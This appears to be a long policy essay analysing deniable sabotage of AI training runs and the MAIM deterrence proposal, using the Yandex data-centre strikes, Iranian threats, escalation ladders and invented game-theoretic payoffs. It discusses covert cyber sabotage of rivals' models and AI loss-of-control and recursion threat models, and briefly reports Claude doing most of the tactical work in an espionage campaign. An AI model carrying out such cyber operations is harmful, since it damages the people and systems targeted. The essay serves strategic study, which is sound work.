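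A second strike disabled several modules of a Yandex data center in Kaluga, the company confirmed in a statement quoted in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). Yandex couldn't give a timeline for repairs. On October 9 Zelensky openly confirmed a strike on a data center and described it as a mirror response, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Зеркальный ответ* (2026). Two days later drones hit Yandex's site in Vladimir, the city where it keeps its third supercomputer. The attack halted the site completely, according to a Telegram channel cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026).

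Ukraine answered attacks on its data centers with attacks on Russian ones, a method Schelling would have recognized. Its president explained the connection in public, so Moscow had little room to misunderstand. Each side evidently understood the other, but both continued their attacks. *Ответ Зеленскому трясёт Киев* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper AiF on October 13, described further strikes on Ukrainian data centers as payback for the attack on Yandex.

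This is weak evidence about a peacetime rivalry, because Russia and Ukraine were already using nearly every weapon they had, and losing a data center had little effect on whether either would keep fighting. A and B are still at peace, which gives them more reason to stop after one exchange. But the Yandex strikes do show that a clear message can fail to achieve its purpose.

### A threat on television

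Iran, itself a victim of sabotage, has since threatened computing infrastructure in other countries. On October 11, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region if the war with the United States escalated sharply again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). He repeated the threat on CNN on November 30, saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). Many American companies have AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

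Rezaei did nearly everything that B's ambassador avoided. He spoke on the record to an American audience, named the targets and stated the condition, which was new American strikes on Iran. If the United States struck and Iran did nothing, everyone would know that Iran had backed down.

Iran's record makes the threat easier to believe. Landymore reports that Iran had already struck data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though not ones used for AI. Rezaei seemed to imply that Iran had so far chosen to spare AI data centers, telling CNN that "this time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers". Few outsiders could check which servers in a building run AI, so this limit may mean little in practice.

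The threat's effect also depends on whether Americans care about the data centers. After the interview aired, many joked online that Iran would be doing them a favor, and some suggested local data centers as targets. The jokes won't reassure the companies that own the sites in the Gulf, but they suggest that Rezaei may have overestimated how much public pressure his threat would put on Washington.

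### Who was blamed, and what they said

| Case | Who was blamed, and how surely | What the accused said | What the target did | Was it read as a message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | The United States and Israel; strong press reporting, no official confirmation | Never admitted it | Replaced the machines; later probably retaliated through hackers | Disputed |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | A private Chinese company working for provincial governments; "likely", according to OpenAI | The embassy rejected "smears" | Banned the accounts and published its findings | FDD saw an attempt to slow a rival |
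| Accounts on X | Chinese operators; "suspected", with no public evidence | No reply in TechRadar's report | Suspended accounts | X saw interference in a debate |
| Strikes on Yandex | Ukraine; certain after Zelensky's statements | Hinted at it, then confirmed it | Russia struck more data centers | Yes, as an answer in kind |
| Threat to Gulf data centers | Iran; made openly | Repeated it on television | No American reply in Cook's report | Yes, as a conditional threat |

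In these five cases, the targets of open acts knew what the other side meant, while deniable acts were either mistaken for something else or left people arguing about their purpose. None of the cases shows a rival giving up a program because of a deniable warning.

### What about training runs?

None of the AI cases above is deniable sabotage of a leading developer's training. The X accounts posing as Americans did not interfere with data center computers. Ukraine's drones hit a Yandex site that trains AI models, but Ukraine soon took responsibility for its campaign, and Yandex is not one of the companies competing for the lead. It is also unclear whether the drones interrupted a training run or damaged the supercomputers.

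The cases that become public are also a biased sample. OpenAI lost nothing by exposing a campaign that almost nobody had noticed. But a company whose largest training run had just been sabotaged might not recognize the sabotage, and if it did, it might prefer to blame the hardware.

A lack of public reports of sabotage would therefore be weak evidence that none had occurred. At the start of 2010, for example, the public record on Natanz showed only that the plant's centrifuges were unreliable. Suppose victims recognize half of the attacks on their training runs and disclose one in five of those they recognize. Each attack then has a 10 percent chance of becoming public, and there is a 35 percent chance that none of ten attacks would.

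## The proposal to deter an AI race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state bidding for world dominance through AI should expect others to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could keep it from trying. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. Whoever sabotaged Natanz never told Iran what would make the attacks stop, and the three think rivals in AI should be much clearer with each other.

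### The premises and the ladder

The argument is that states would fear a rival that alone had superintelligence. That rival might invent weapons they couldn't resist, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Other states would rather disable the project than risk either outcome. They also have the means, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centers that are hard to hide or bury. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, adds that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax.

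The possible attacks form an escalation ladder. State B starts with espionage to find out what State A is building. If the findings worry B, it can move up to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil A's work. The collapse of A's training run belongs in this category if B caused it. The next steps are cyberattacks that B doesn't try to hide, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

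Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states need to work to maintain this arrangement. They want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that a rival recognizes each step and knows what comes next. They want data centers built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want enough transparency, including inspections, for B to tell whether a data center is being used to pursue superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In effect, A would have to leave its most valuable project vulnerable to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states explicitly that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it.

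### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell which one Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang meant. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two. The prediction is that the United States won't develop superintelligence alone, because China will sabotage the attempt or threaten to. The advice is that governments should encourage this situation, because it is the safest realistic way to develop superintelligence slowly. *Superintelligence Strategy* defends both, though it denies advocating attacks.

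Someone could accept the prediction but reject the advice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game, starting with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other.

Some invented payoffs show why. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither commits sabotage and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Whatever the other side does, each side gets 1 more from sabotage than from restraint, so both choose sabotage and get 1 instead of 3. Neither can deter the other by threatening to respond to its choice, because both choose at the same time. So even if states sabotage each other's AI programs, as the prediction requires, the threat of sabotage may not restrain anyone.

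The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligence, has seen something similar in tabletop exercises where people play the governments of the United States and China. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that the players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The sample is small, and players in a game don't fear a real war.

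Neither government seems to be thinking along these lines yet. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there, and that most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as building the most capable model.

### Preventing instead of punishing

Nuclear deterrence works by punishment. A state that launches first can't destroy all of its enemy's missiles, so it expects the enemy to destroy it in return. MAIM instead threatens to make the forbidden project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM more closely resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

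Mazarr, a strategist at the research organization RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI sabotage has any of seven features that they see in nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond, and easy to trace. The victim's missiles survive the attack, reach their targets, and don't launch without an order, and everybody understands all of this.

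Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether B's weapons would survive an attack or whether B could trace one. That makes some of the seven features irrelevant. But B still has to detect the forbidden project in time, and A still has to know how B will respond.

Denial also has a weakness that punishment lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as a state whose program its rival wrecks. A might therefore decide that it has little to lose by trying. If success is worth *V* to A, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage makes it fail with probability *p*, A goes ahead whenever

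(1 − *p*)*V* > *C*.

Suppose A gains 100 from success and gives up 5 to make the attempt. To deter A, B has to make failure more than 95 percent likely. If B also imposes a punishment that takes 50 from A whenever the attempt fails, the necessary probability drops to about 63 percent. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to slide toward punishment. B's sabotage has to be closer to certain as the prize grows, and *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as control of the world. B can avoid that requirement by threatening things A values more than the training run, but that raises the risk of a wider war.

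### Can B see what A is doing?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't watch each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. Progress can also come faster than spies can report it, and a rival would have at least a dozen American frontier laboratories to watch.

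Overestimating a rival's AI progress and underestimating it are both dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is surging ahead, and sabotages what is only a harmless project to build a national cloud computing service. In the opposite case, American spies overlook a new kind of model and China gets superintelligence first. Because underestimating a rival looks worse, a nervous government will tend to overestimate it.

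The agents B uses to monitor A's progress can also steal A's methods, so A has good reason to treat the monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposal at least includes remedies, such as checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the world would be calm without MAIM. But a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects depends more on distinguishing them from harmless ones than a policy of waiting does.

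MIRI also thinks the remedies are circular. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives B the leverage to demand inspections. But B can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't see, and it can't see them until it has the inspections. B could instead threaten targets it can already see, such as every very large data center, though many of those would be harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary spying and move to inspections later. That could work if the spying is good enough to keep B from attacking the wrong projects in the meantime.

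### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. AI systems would design their successors, which would design better ones, with little human oversight. A small lead could then grow quickly into an enormous one, and the risk of losing control would be highest.

MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which B could react. If a recursion takes days or weeks, B might not notice it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also say inspections would let states agree on earlier lines with more room for error.

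A late line is a bigger problem when it is also blurry, and this one is blurry because research is automated gradually. A can hand over one more task each month without ever appearing to violate the line, a tactic known as salami slicing. A could also get close to a recursion without aiming for one. A model trained to program better will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can't reliably predict how good it will be. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, so an inspector who approved the training run might still miss the dangerous step.

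Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how devastating the attack would have to be. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

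These examples show that a vague line can deter, but in both the act itself is easy to see. Everybody would notice if the American power grid went down, and NATO can track a jet on radar. The only uncertainty is how far an act must go to cross the line. With a recursion, B would also be unsure whether anything had happened.

MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because outsiders can see a factory more easily than an experiment. But this line would hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, which makes it harder to get anyone to accept it.

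### How much would sabotage delay?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that A can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere. In time, A might also spread the work over many sites or put it underground. MIRI cites Stuxnet, which left most of the centrifuges at Natanz intact. A company that finds its model corrupted can restore the last uncorrupted copy, if it has one.

Destroyed chips are easier to replace when A's stock is growing quickly. Suppose the stock doubles every year and B destroys half of it. If A keeps building at the planned rate, it will reach next year's target only about three months late. B would do more lasting harm by cutting off the supply of new chips, which Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could do for months or years, though this would affect many countries besides A.

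Whether a delay is enough depends on what B wants. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending MAIM, argued that B's security depends on the gap between the two countries rather than on how capable either country's AI is. Suppose B is nine months behind, and sabotage sets A back three months every year. B catches up in three years without stopping A's program. But if A does the same to B, the gap stays the same. On this view, B would gain as much from stealing A's model as from wrecking it, since theft also closes the gap.

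Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that even if a determined A keeps going, the threat forces it to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and may lead it to choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking B. If A refuses all talks and fortifies everything, B at least learns what kind of rival it has. By this argument, the threat of sabotage can be useful without stopping A, but MAIM then offers less security, since A could still reach superintelligence.

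The other doubt is whether B would dare to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that A can threaten to retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. These objections are strong against the upper rungs of the ladder but weaker against covert sabotage, where B needs to reach only one project and can hope that A won't be sure who did it.

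### Delaney's odds

Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and assigns a probability to each, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70% | Nuclear weapons may still protect China |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up |
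| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% | Hawks may prevail, or sabotage may not work well enough |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which Delaney calls the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already includes a six-month delay. By these numbers, the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that China attacks successfully and the United States then backs down.

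The estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, which is that the United States holds back because it expects sabotage. China would then never need to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney mentions that Washington might choose not to race, or at least not visibly, but doesn't count such cases in the 25 percent. The estimate is therefore more a measure of how well sabotage would work than of how well the threat of it would deter.

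The first premise is probably the most important, because without it China has little reason to take the risk. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers both sides of the question. In one chapter, Fearon argues that a careful nuclear power could preserve its ability to retaliate by using decoys, isolated computer systems and alternative delivery systems. In another, Karl Mueller warns that leaders will act on what they believe about AI. If Beijing is convinced that American superintelligence would disarm it, the premise holds even if Fearon is right.

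Even if all three premises are true, Delaney thinks whether MAIM is a good idea depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with the Chinese government. Someone who wants MAIM should build remote data centers and leave them somewhat open to foreign hackers, while someone who wants the United States to win should harden the data centers and promise severe retaliation. Both should want better ways to verify an agreement.

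### What 2026 changed

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that their unreleased models had found. Arnold's objection looks stronger after that, because a foreign government couldn't have learned what those models could do by counting chips. The companies could also have kept the findings secret.

The same models could also help a government spy on its rival and break into its computers. This could support MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, which needs the country that is behind to be able to see and sabotage the AI projects of the one that is ahead. But the leading country gets the best models first and can use them to find and repair its own weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better monitoring may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of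 missile attacks alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

AI systems also took over more of the work of AI research in 2026, with people still in charge. This helps MAIM's supporters, since officials can no longer dismiss a recursion as science fiction, but it also shows how hard the line would be to apply. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work while people approved a few important moves. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that was autonomous, even with the full records. A company could run its research the same way and truthfully say that it hadn't reached full autonomy, and B would have to judge this from abroad without the records.

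If the gap between American and Chinese models is as small as some estimates suggest, China has less reason to sabotage anything, and Delaney's first premise is less likely to be true. But the commenter who defended MAIM argued that a lead of a few months could turn into a very large difference in capability during a recursion. So a small gap today reassures B only if B expects progress to stay gradual, as Mazarr does.

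Delaney thought physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behavior, but that obstacle has since shrunk. Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers, and Iran has made televised threats against AI facilities in the Gulf. But these were acts of war or threats of retaliation, and none of the three governments was trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

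### Can the covert rung work as a threat?

Covert sabotage is the first attack on the ladder, so A would probably experience it before any other. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the readiness to sabotage should be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows. It also favors cyberattacks that leave few signs, because they cause less diplomatic trouble. These goals conflict, because if A mistakes an attack for a hardware fault, it learns nothing about what B will tolerate, even if the attack ruins the run.

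Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter A regardless of who is behind it. They are partly right. If B and C would both wreck a recursion, A doesn't need to know which of them did it, but it does need to know that the recursion was the reason for the sabotage. If A thinks its runs fail at random, it has no reason to prefer a safer kind of run.

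Suppose, for example, that A can choose between an ordinary run worth 60 if it succeeds and a recursion worth 100 if it succeeds, and that accidents ruin 10 percent of each. The ordinary run is then worth 54 on average, so A prefers it only if A thinks the recursion is more than 46 percent likely to fail. B has secretly decided to sabotage recursions, which raises their chance of failure to 60 percent. A can't tell sabotage from an accident, and at first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B has such a policy.

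| What A has seen | A's belief that B has the policy | Expected chance that a recursion fails | Average value of a recursion | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 80 | Recursion |
| One failed recursion | 60% | 40% | 60 | Recursion |
| Two failed recursions | 90% | 55% | 45 | Ordinary run |
| No failures, but a private warning it finds 80% believable | 80% | 50% | 50 | Ordinary run |

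A learns from sabotage to avoid recursions, but only after two failures. Each attempt has a 40 percent chance of succeeding despite B's efforts, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the first two would succeed, and MAIM is supposed to prevent even one success. The warning deters A before it has tried anything, as long as A thinks the warning is more than 72 percent likely to be true.

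If B's spies mistake ordinary runs for recursions, B will wreck some ordinary runs too, and A will have less reason to avoid the recursion. For example, if ordinary runs fail 30 percent of the time, the recursion has to be more than 58 percent likely to fail before A gives it up.

B can also lose its ability to sabotage A by using it, if A discovers how the sabotage worked. If A fixed the flaw and the failure rate for recursions fell from 60 to 40 percent, A would go ahead with a recursion even if it were certain of B's policy, because 40 percent is below the 46 percent that would stop it. A missile threat doesn't weaken in this way. Mazarr wants the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in any case, as do Frelinger and Mueller (2026) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and that would weaken the covert rung further.

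Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, as a fallback when all other communication fails, a state can use early escalations to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. This fits an open cyberattack fairly well, but it fits covert sabotage badly unless the state has already told the rival privately what the line is.

Even with such a warning, A may doubt that B would escalate further. Each step is supposed to deter A by convincing it that a worse one will follow. But B may have chosen a deniable attack because it feared an open fight, which is O'Rourke's objection to covert signals in general. Mueller notes that covert attacks undermine threats of punishment, so A's threats would do little to stop B from attacking covertly again. A could therefore expect B to sabotage another training run but doubt that B would bomb a data center. If A thinks it can tolerate losing a run occasionally, it will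 keep going.

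## When deniable sabotage calms or worsens the race

When State B damages A's training run as a limited warning, it can't control how A interprets the damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A has a 0.6 chance of noticing it. If A notices, it has a 0.7 chance of judging the damage deliberate, then a 0.7 chance of tracing it to B, and finally a 0.5 chance of reading it as the limited warning B intended. B's message would then get through only about 15% of the time.

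There is about a 15 percent chance (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5) that A understands the sabotage as a warning from B. Another 15 percent of the time, A correctly blames B but thinks a wider attack has begun. A blames somebody else about 13 percent of the time. In the other 58 percent of cases, A either doesn't notice the sabotage or takes it for an accident.

### What A does next

The effects in this table are guesses about how a government would probably react.

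| What A believes | Chance | Pace | Secrecy | Security spending | Caution about safety | Wish to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened | 40% | Slower, for no known reason | Same | Same | Same, but tests may miss the damage | None |
| It was an accident | 18% | Slower for a while | Same | Same; more on reliability | Slightly higher | None |
| C did it | 13% | Probably faster | Higher | Higher, partly against the wrong threat | Lower | High, against C |
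| B sent a limited warning | 15% | Slower if A complies | Same, or lower if talks begin | Higher | Higher if A complies | Low |
| B has begun a campaign | 15% | Faster | Much higher | Much higher | Lower | High |

If A doesn't notice the damage, its engineers might blame a disappointing model on a method that works and abandon it, or buy more chips to make up for a fault they don't know about. If A notices the damage but blames the hardware, it will save copies of the model more often and replace suspect machines. These steps also protect it against B's next attempt.

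Blaming C is worse for everyone except perhaps B. A prepares for C's usual methods and may punish C for something it didn't do. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing senior American security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack proved key to shaping the international response.

If A understands the warning, it can shrink its next run and publicly blame the hardware. It will still spend more on security, because it won't want to have to give in again. If A thinks a campaign has begun, it will probably hide the project, stop publishing its methods and tell its engineers to hurry. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites Nick Bostrom's concern that competition could lead companies or states to close off AI development entirely, which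 would prevent proper oversight by outsiders.

### Which step should AI tools improve?

The next table shows what would happen to 1,000 such acts if A became perfect at one step and stayed the same at the others.

| What A does perfectly | Understands the warning | Sees a wider attack | Blames the wrong party | Sees nothing or an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 147 | 126 | 580 |
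| Notices damage | 245 | 245 | 210 | 300 |
| Judges whether it was deliberate | 210 | 210 | 180 | 400 |
| Traces it to the right state | 210 | 210 | 0 | 580 |
| Reads the intention | 294 | 0 | 126 | 580 |

Reading B's intention correctly matters most, but AI tools for investigating attacks do little to help with that. A can use them to learn which machine failed or whose malware was on it, but not how much B wants or when B would stop.

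Of the steps these tools improve, detecting damage gets the most warnings through, but it also increases misunderstandings in the same proportion. Once A believes the damage was deliberate, it has a 35 percent chance of getting both the culprit and the meaning right. Better detection doesn't change that chance, but better tracing does. Perfect tracing removes all 126 cases of wrong blame, though in 63 of them A now correctly blames B but overestimates what B is planning.

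The ability to attribute covert attacks seems less clearly good than Karl Mueller suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he calls it "unequivocally desirable". If AI tools raised the chances of noticing, judging and tracing to 0.9 each, B's warning would arrive 36 percent of the time instead of 15. But A would also see a wider attack 36 percent of the time and blame the wrong party 8 percent of the time, raising the combined chance of these two dangerous outcomes from 27 to 45 percent.

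### The case that sabotage calms the race

The best argument for sabotage is that it might prevent a war. If B fears that A will soon be much stronger, and A can't reliably promise not to exploit that strength, B might prefer war now to submission later. *Hassling* (Schram 2021) shows in a formal model that limited attacks to weaken a rising rival, or "hassling", can prevent a larger war and leave both sides better off than the war would have.

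Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and B expects to get only 20 if A's program succeeds. A war now would destroy 20 and leave B with 35 and A with 45, so B prefers war to waiting. If sabotage destroys only 5 and leaves B with 40 and A with 55, both do better than in a war. A would prefer to get 80, but B would go to war to prevent that.

Schram's three cases are Israel's strike on the suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007, American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The Israeli strike fits best, since no war between Israel and Syria followed. But the operations against Iraq ended in the 2003 invasion, and Russia invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale in 2022. In those two cases, limited attacks at most delayed a war, as sabotage did at Natanz.

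*Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason low-level conflict might prevent a war. If the harassment would continue even after a war, winning would gain the victor less, so the declining state would have less reason to start one. This would apply to B if it expected sabotage of its AI program to continue even after it had defeated A.

Delaying a war still helps if people use the time well. Officials can negotiate, and researchers can work on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. But safety research may depend on having advanced models to study. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the arguments for racing in *Against racing to AGI*, which opposes racing. If that is true, wrecking A's most capable model also takes away the system that A's safety researchers most need to examine.

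Sabotage could also calm the race by showing that a lead can be contested. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everybody. Whether a state pauses depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, how far apart the two states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. A mutual pause is stable under a wider range of conditions when the winner gains less or when neither side can be sure of succeeding.

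If A learns that B can spoil its training runs, it may expect to gain less from being ahead and feel less certain of finishing. Both effects would favor a pause. But for Roussel and colleagues, hostility between the states adds to the value of winning, and sabotage increases that hostility. In some versions of the model, both states would rather pause together than race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. Sabotage is a poor way to build that trust, especially when the saboteur denies it.

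### The case that it makes matters worse

A state that is good at sabotage can encourage the behavior it wants to stop. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) suggests that this may have happened with Iraq. In 1998, after Iraq turned away inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Saddam Hussein may have concluded that further defiance would bring another limited attack, and so taken risks that he would have avoided if invasion had been the only likely response. The logic doesn't depend on this case, where nobody can be sure what he was thinking.

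In an invented example, A can choose a modest AI program worth 50, which B will tolerate, or an all-out program worth 100. War is worth −100 to A. If B can't sabotage anything, the all-out program has a 40 percent chance of causing a war, so it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average, and A chooses the modest program.

Now B becomes good at sabotage. If A tries the all-out program, B sabotages it 60 percent of the time, which gives A a payoff of 60. B goes to war 10 percent of the time and does nothing the remaining 30 percent. The all-out program is then worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 56 to A, so A chooses it. B's new skill has raised the risk of war from zero to 10 percent because it made the all-out program less dangerous for A.

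Schram also found that better sabotage can make a state too predictable. B may be unwilling to go to war over A's program, but A can't be certain of that and may hold back. If A knows that B can sabotage the program instead, it expects sabotage rather than war, so B can no longer deter it by bluffing. For a broad class of models, Schram proved that emboldening the rival and becoming predictable are the only two ways such an improvement can leave a state worse off. A state may therefore have good reason to turn down a better sabotage capability even when it is free.

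Sabotage also looks like racing. According to *Against racing to AGI*, a racing state prioritizes slowing its competitors' programs and avoiding anything that slows its own. If A discovers that B wrecked A's run, A can reasonably conclude that B has entered the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum otherwise think racing is against a state's interests, but they concede that it may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race.

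If A expects more sabotage, it has a reason to hurry even if it would otherwise have been content to go slowly. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could prevent the attack.

Once A and B have sabotaged each other a few times, a third state, C, could set them against each other with a single well-timed attack, or with a convincing piece of false evidence after an accident. Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI will make such deception possible on a broad scale, including by third parties. It would be most dangerous during a crisis, when officials have little time to check the evidence they receive.

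### Who would launch a preventive attack?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. MAIM's supporters mainly expect the country that is behind to attack the leader, but *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that the leader may be the greater danger. The paper considers three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

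Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, think the decision whether to take preventive action depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They expect the danger to be greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders think it will arrive quickly and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead.

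Successful sabotage affects these variables differently for B and for A. It makes B less likely to launch a preventive attack, because it reduces the shift in power that B fears and gives B a less drastic option than bombing data centers. But A now has evidence that B is an enemy that will use force, so A is more likely to think conflict is inevitable. If A later gets AGI first, its memory of the sabotage may help persuade it to attack B's program to keep its monopoly.

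Mueller suggests that China might not want to attack at all, because its leaders could let the Americans get to AGI first, steal or copy what they need, and try to put it to better use. Sabotaging American companies would then wreck research that China hoped to copy.

Mazarr doubts that there would be a preventive war because superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Some of its advantages will take years to matter, since people still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. B would then face no single moment when it had to act or accept permanent defeat. Mazarr acknowledges that this could change if one dramatic threshold appeared, or if leaders came to believe in one.

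The prospect of sabotage may itself make leaders look for such a threshold. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary by RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), warns that under MAIM each side would watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

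Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI programs abroad, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society to withstand attacks and accidents involving AI. The promise would protect better against missile strikes than against covert sabotage, because a state could carry out sabotage secretly and deny it. This is probably one reason Mazarr centers the strategy on resilience.

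### If defenses defeat covert sabotage

*Against racing to AGI* warns that better defenses against covert sabotage might leave B with military strikes as its only option. Whether that worry is justified depends on how much B fears A's success and on how well a strike would work.

Suppose B expects to lose an amount *L* if A succeeds. Covert sabotage costs B 10 and stops A with probability *s*. A strike costs B 60 and stops A with probability *k*. B compares its expected losses:

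- Doing nothing: *L*
- Covert sabotage: (1 − *s*)*L* + 10
- A strike: (1 − *k*)*L* + 60

With weak defenses, let *s* be 0.5 and *k* be 0.8. Strong defenses against sabotage cut *s* to 0.1, and strong defenses against strikes cut *k* to 0.4. B then does the following, depending on the size of *L*:

| A's defenses | B does nothing | B sabotages covertly | B strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak against both | Below 20 | 20 to 167 | Above 167 |
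| Strong against sabotage only | Below 75 | Never | Above 75 |
| Strong against both | Below 100 | 100 to 167 | Above 167 |
| Strong against strikes only | Below 20 | Above 20 | Never |

Defending only against covert sabotage deters some rivals but pushes others to attack openly. If A does this, a B with a moderate expected loss from A's success, say 50, gives up and does nothing. But a B that expects to lose 90 switches from sabotaging A to bombing it. If A also protects itself against strikes, that B does nothing either.

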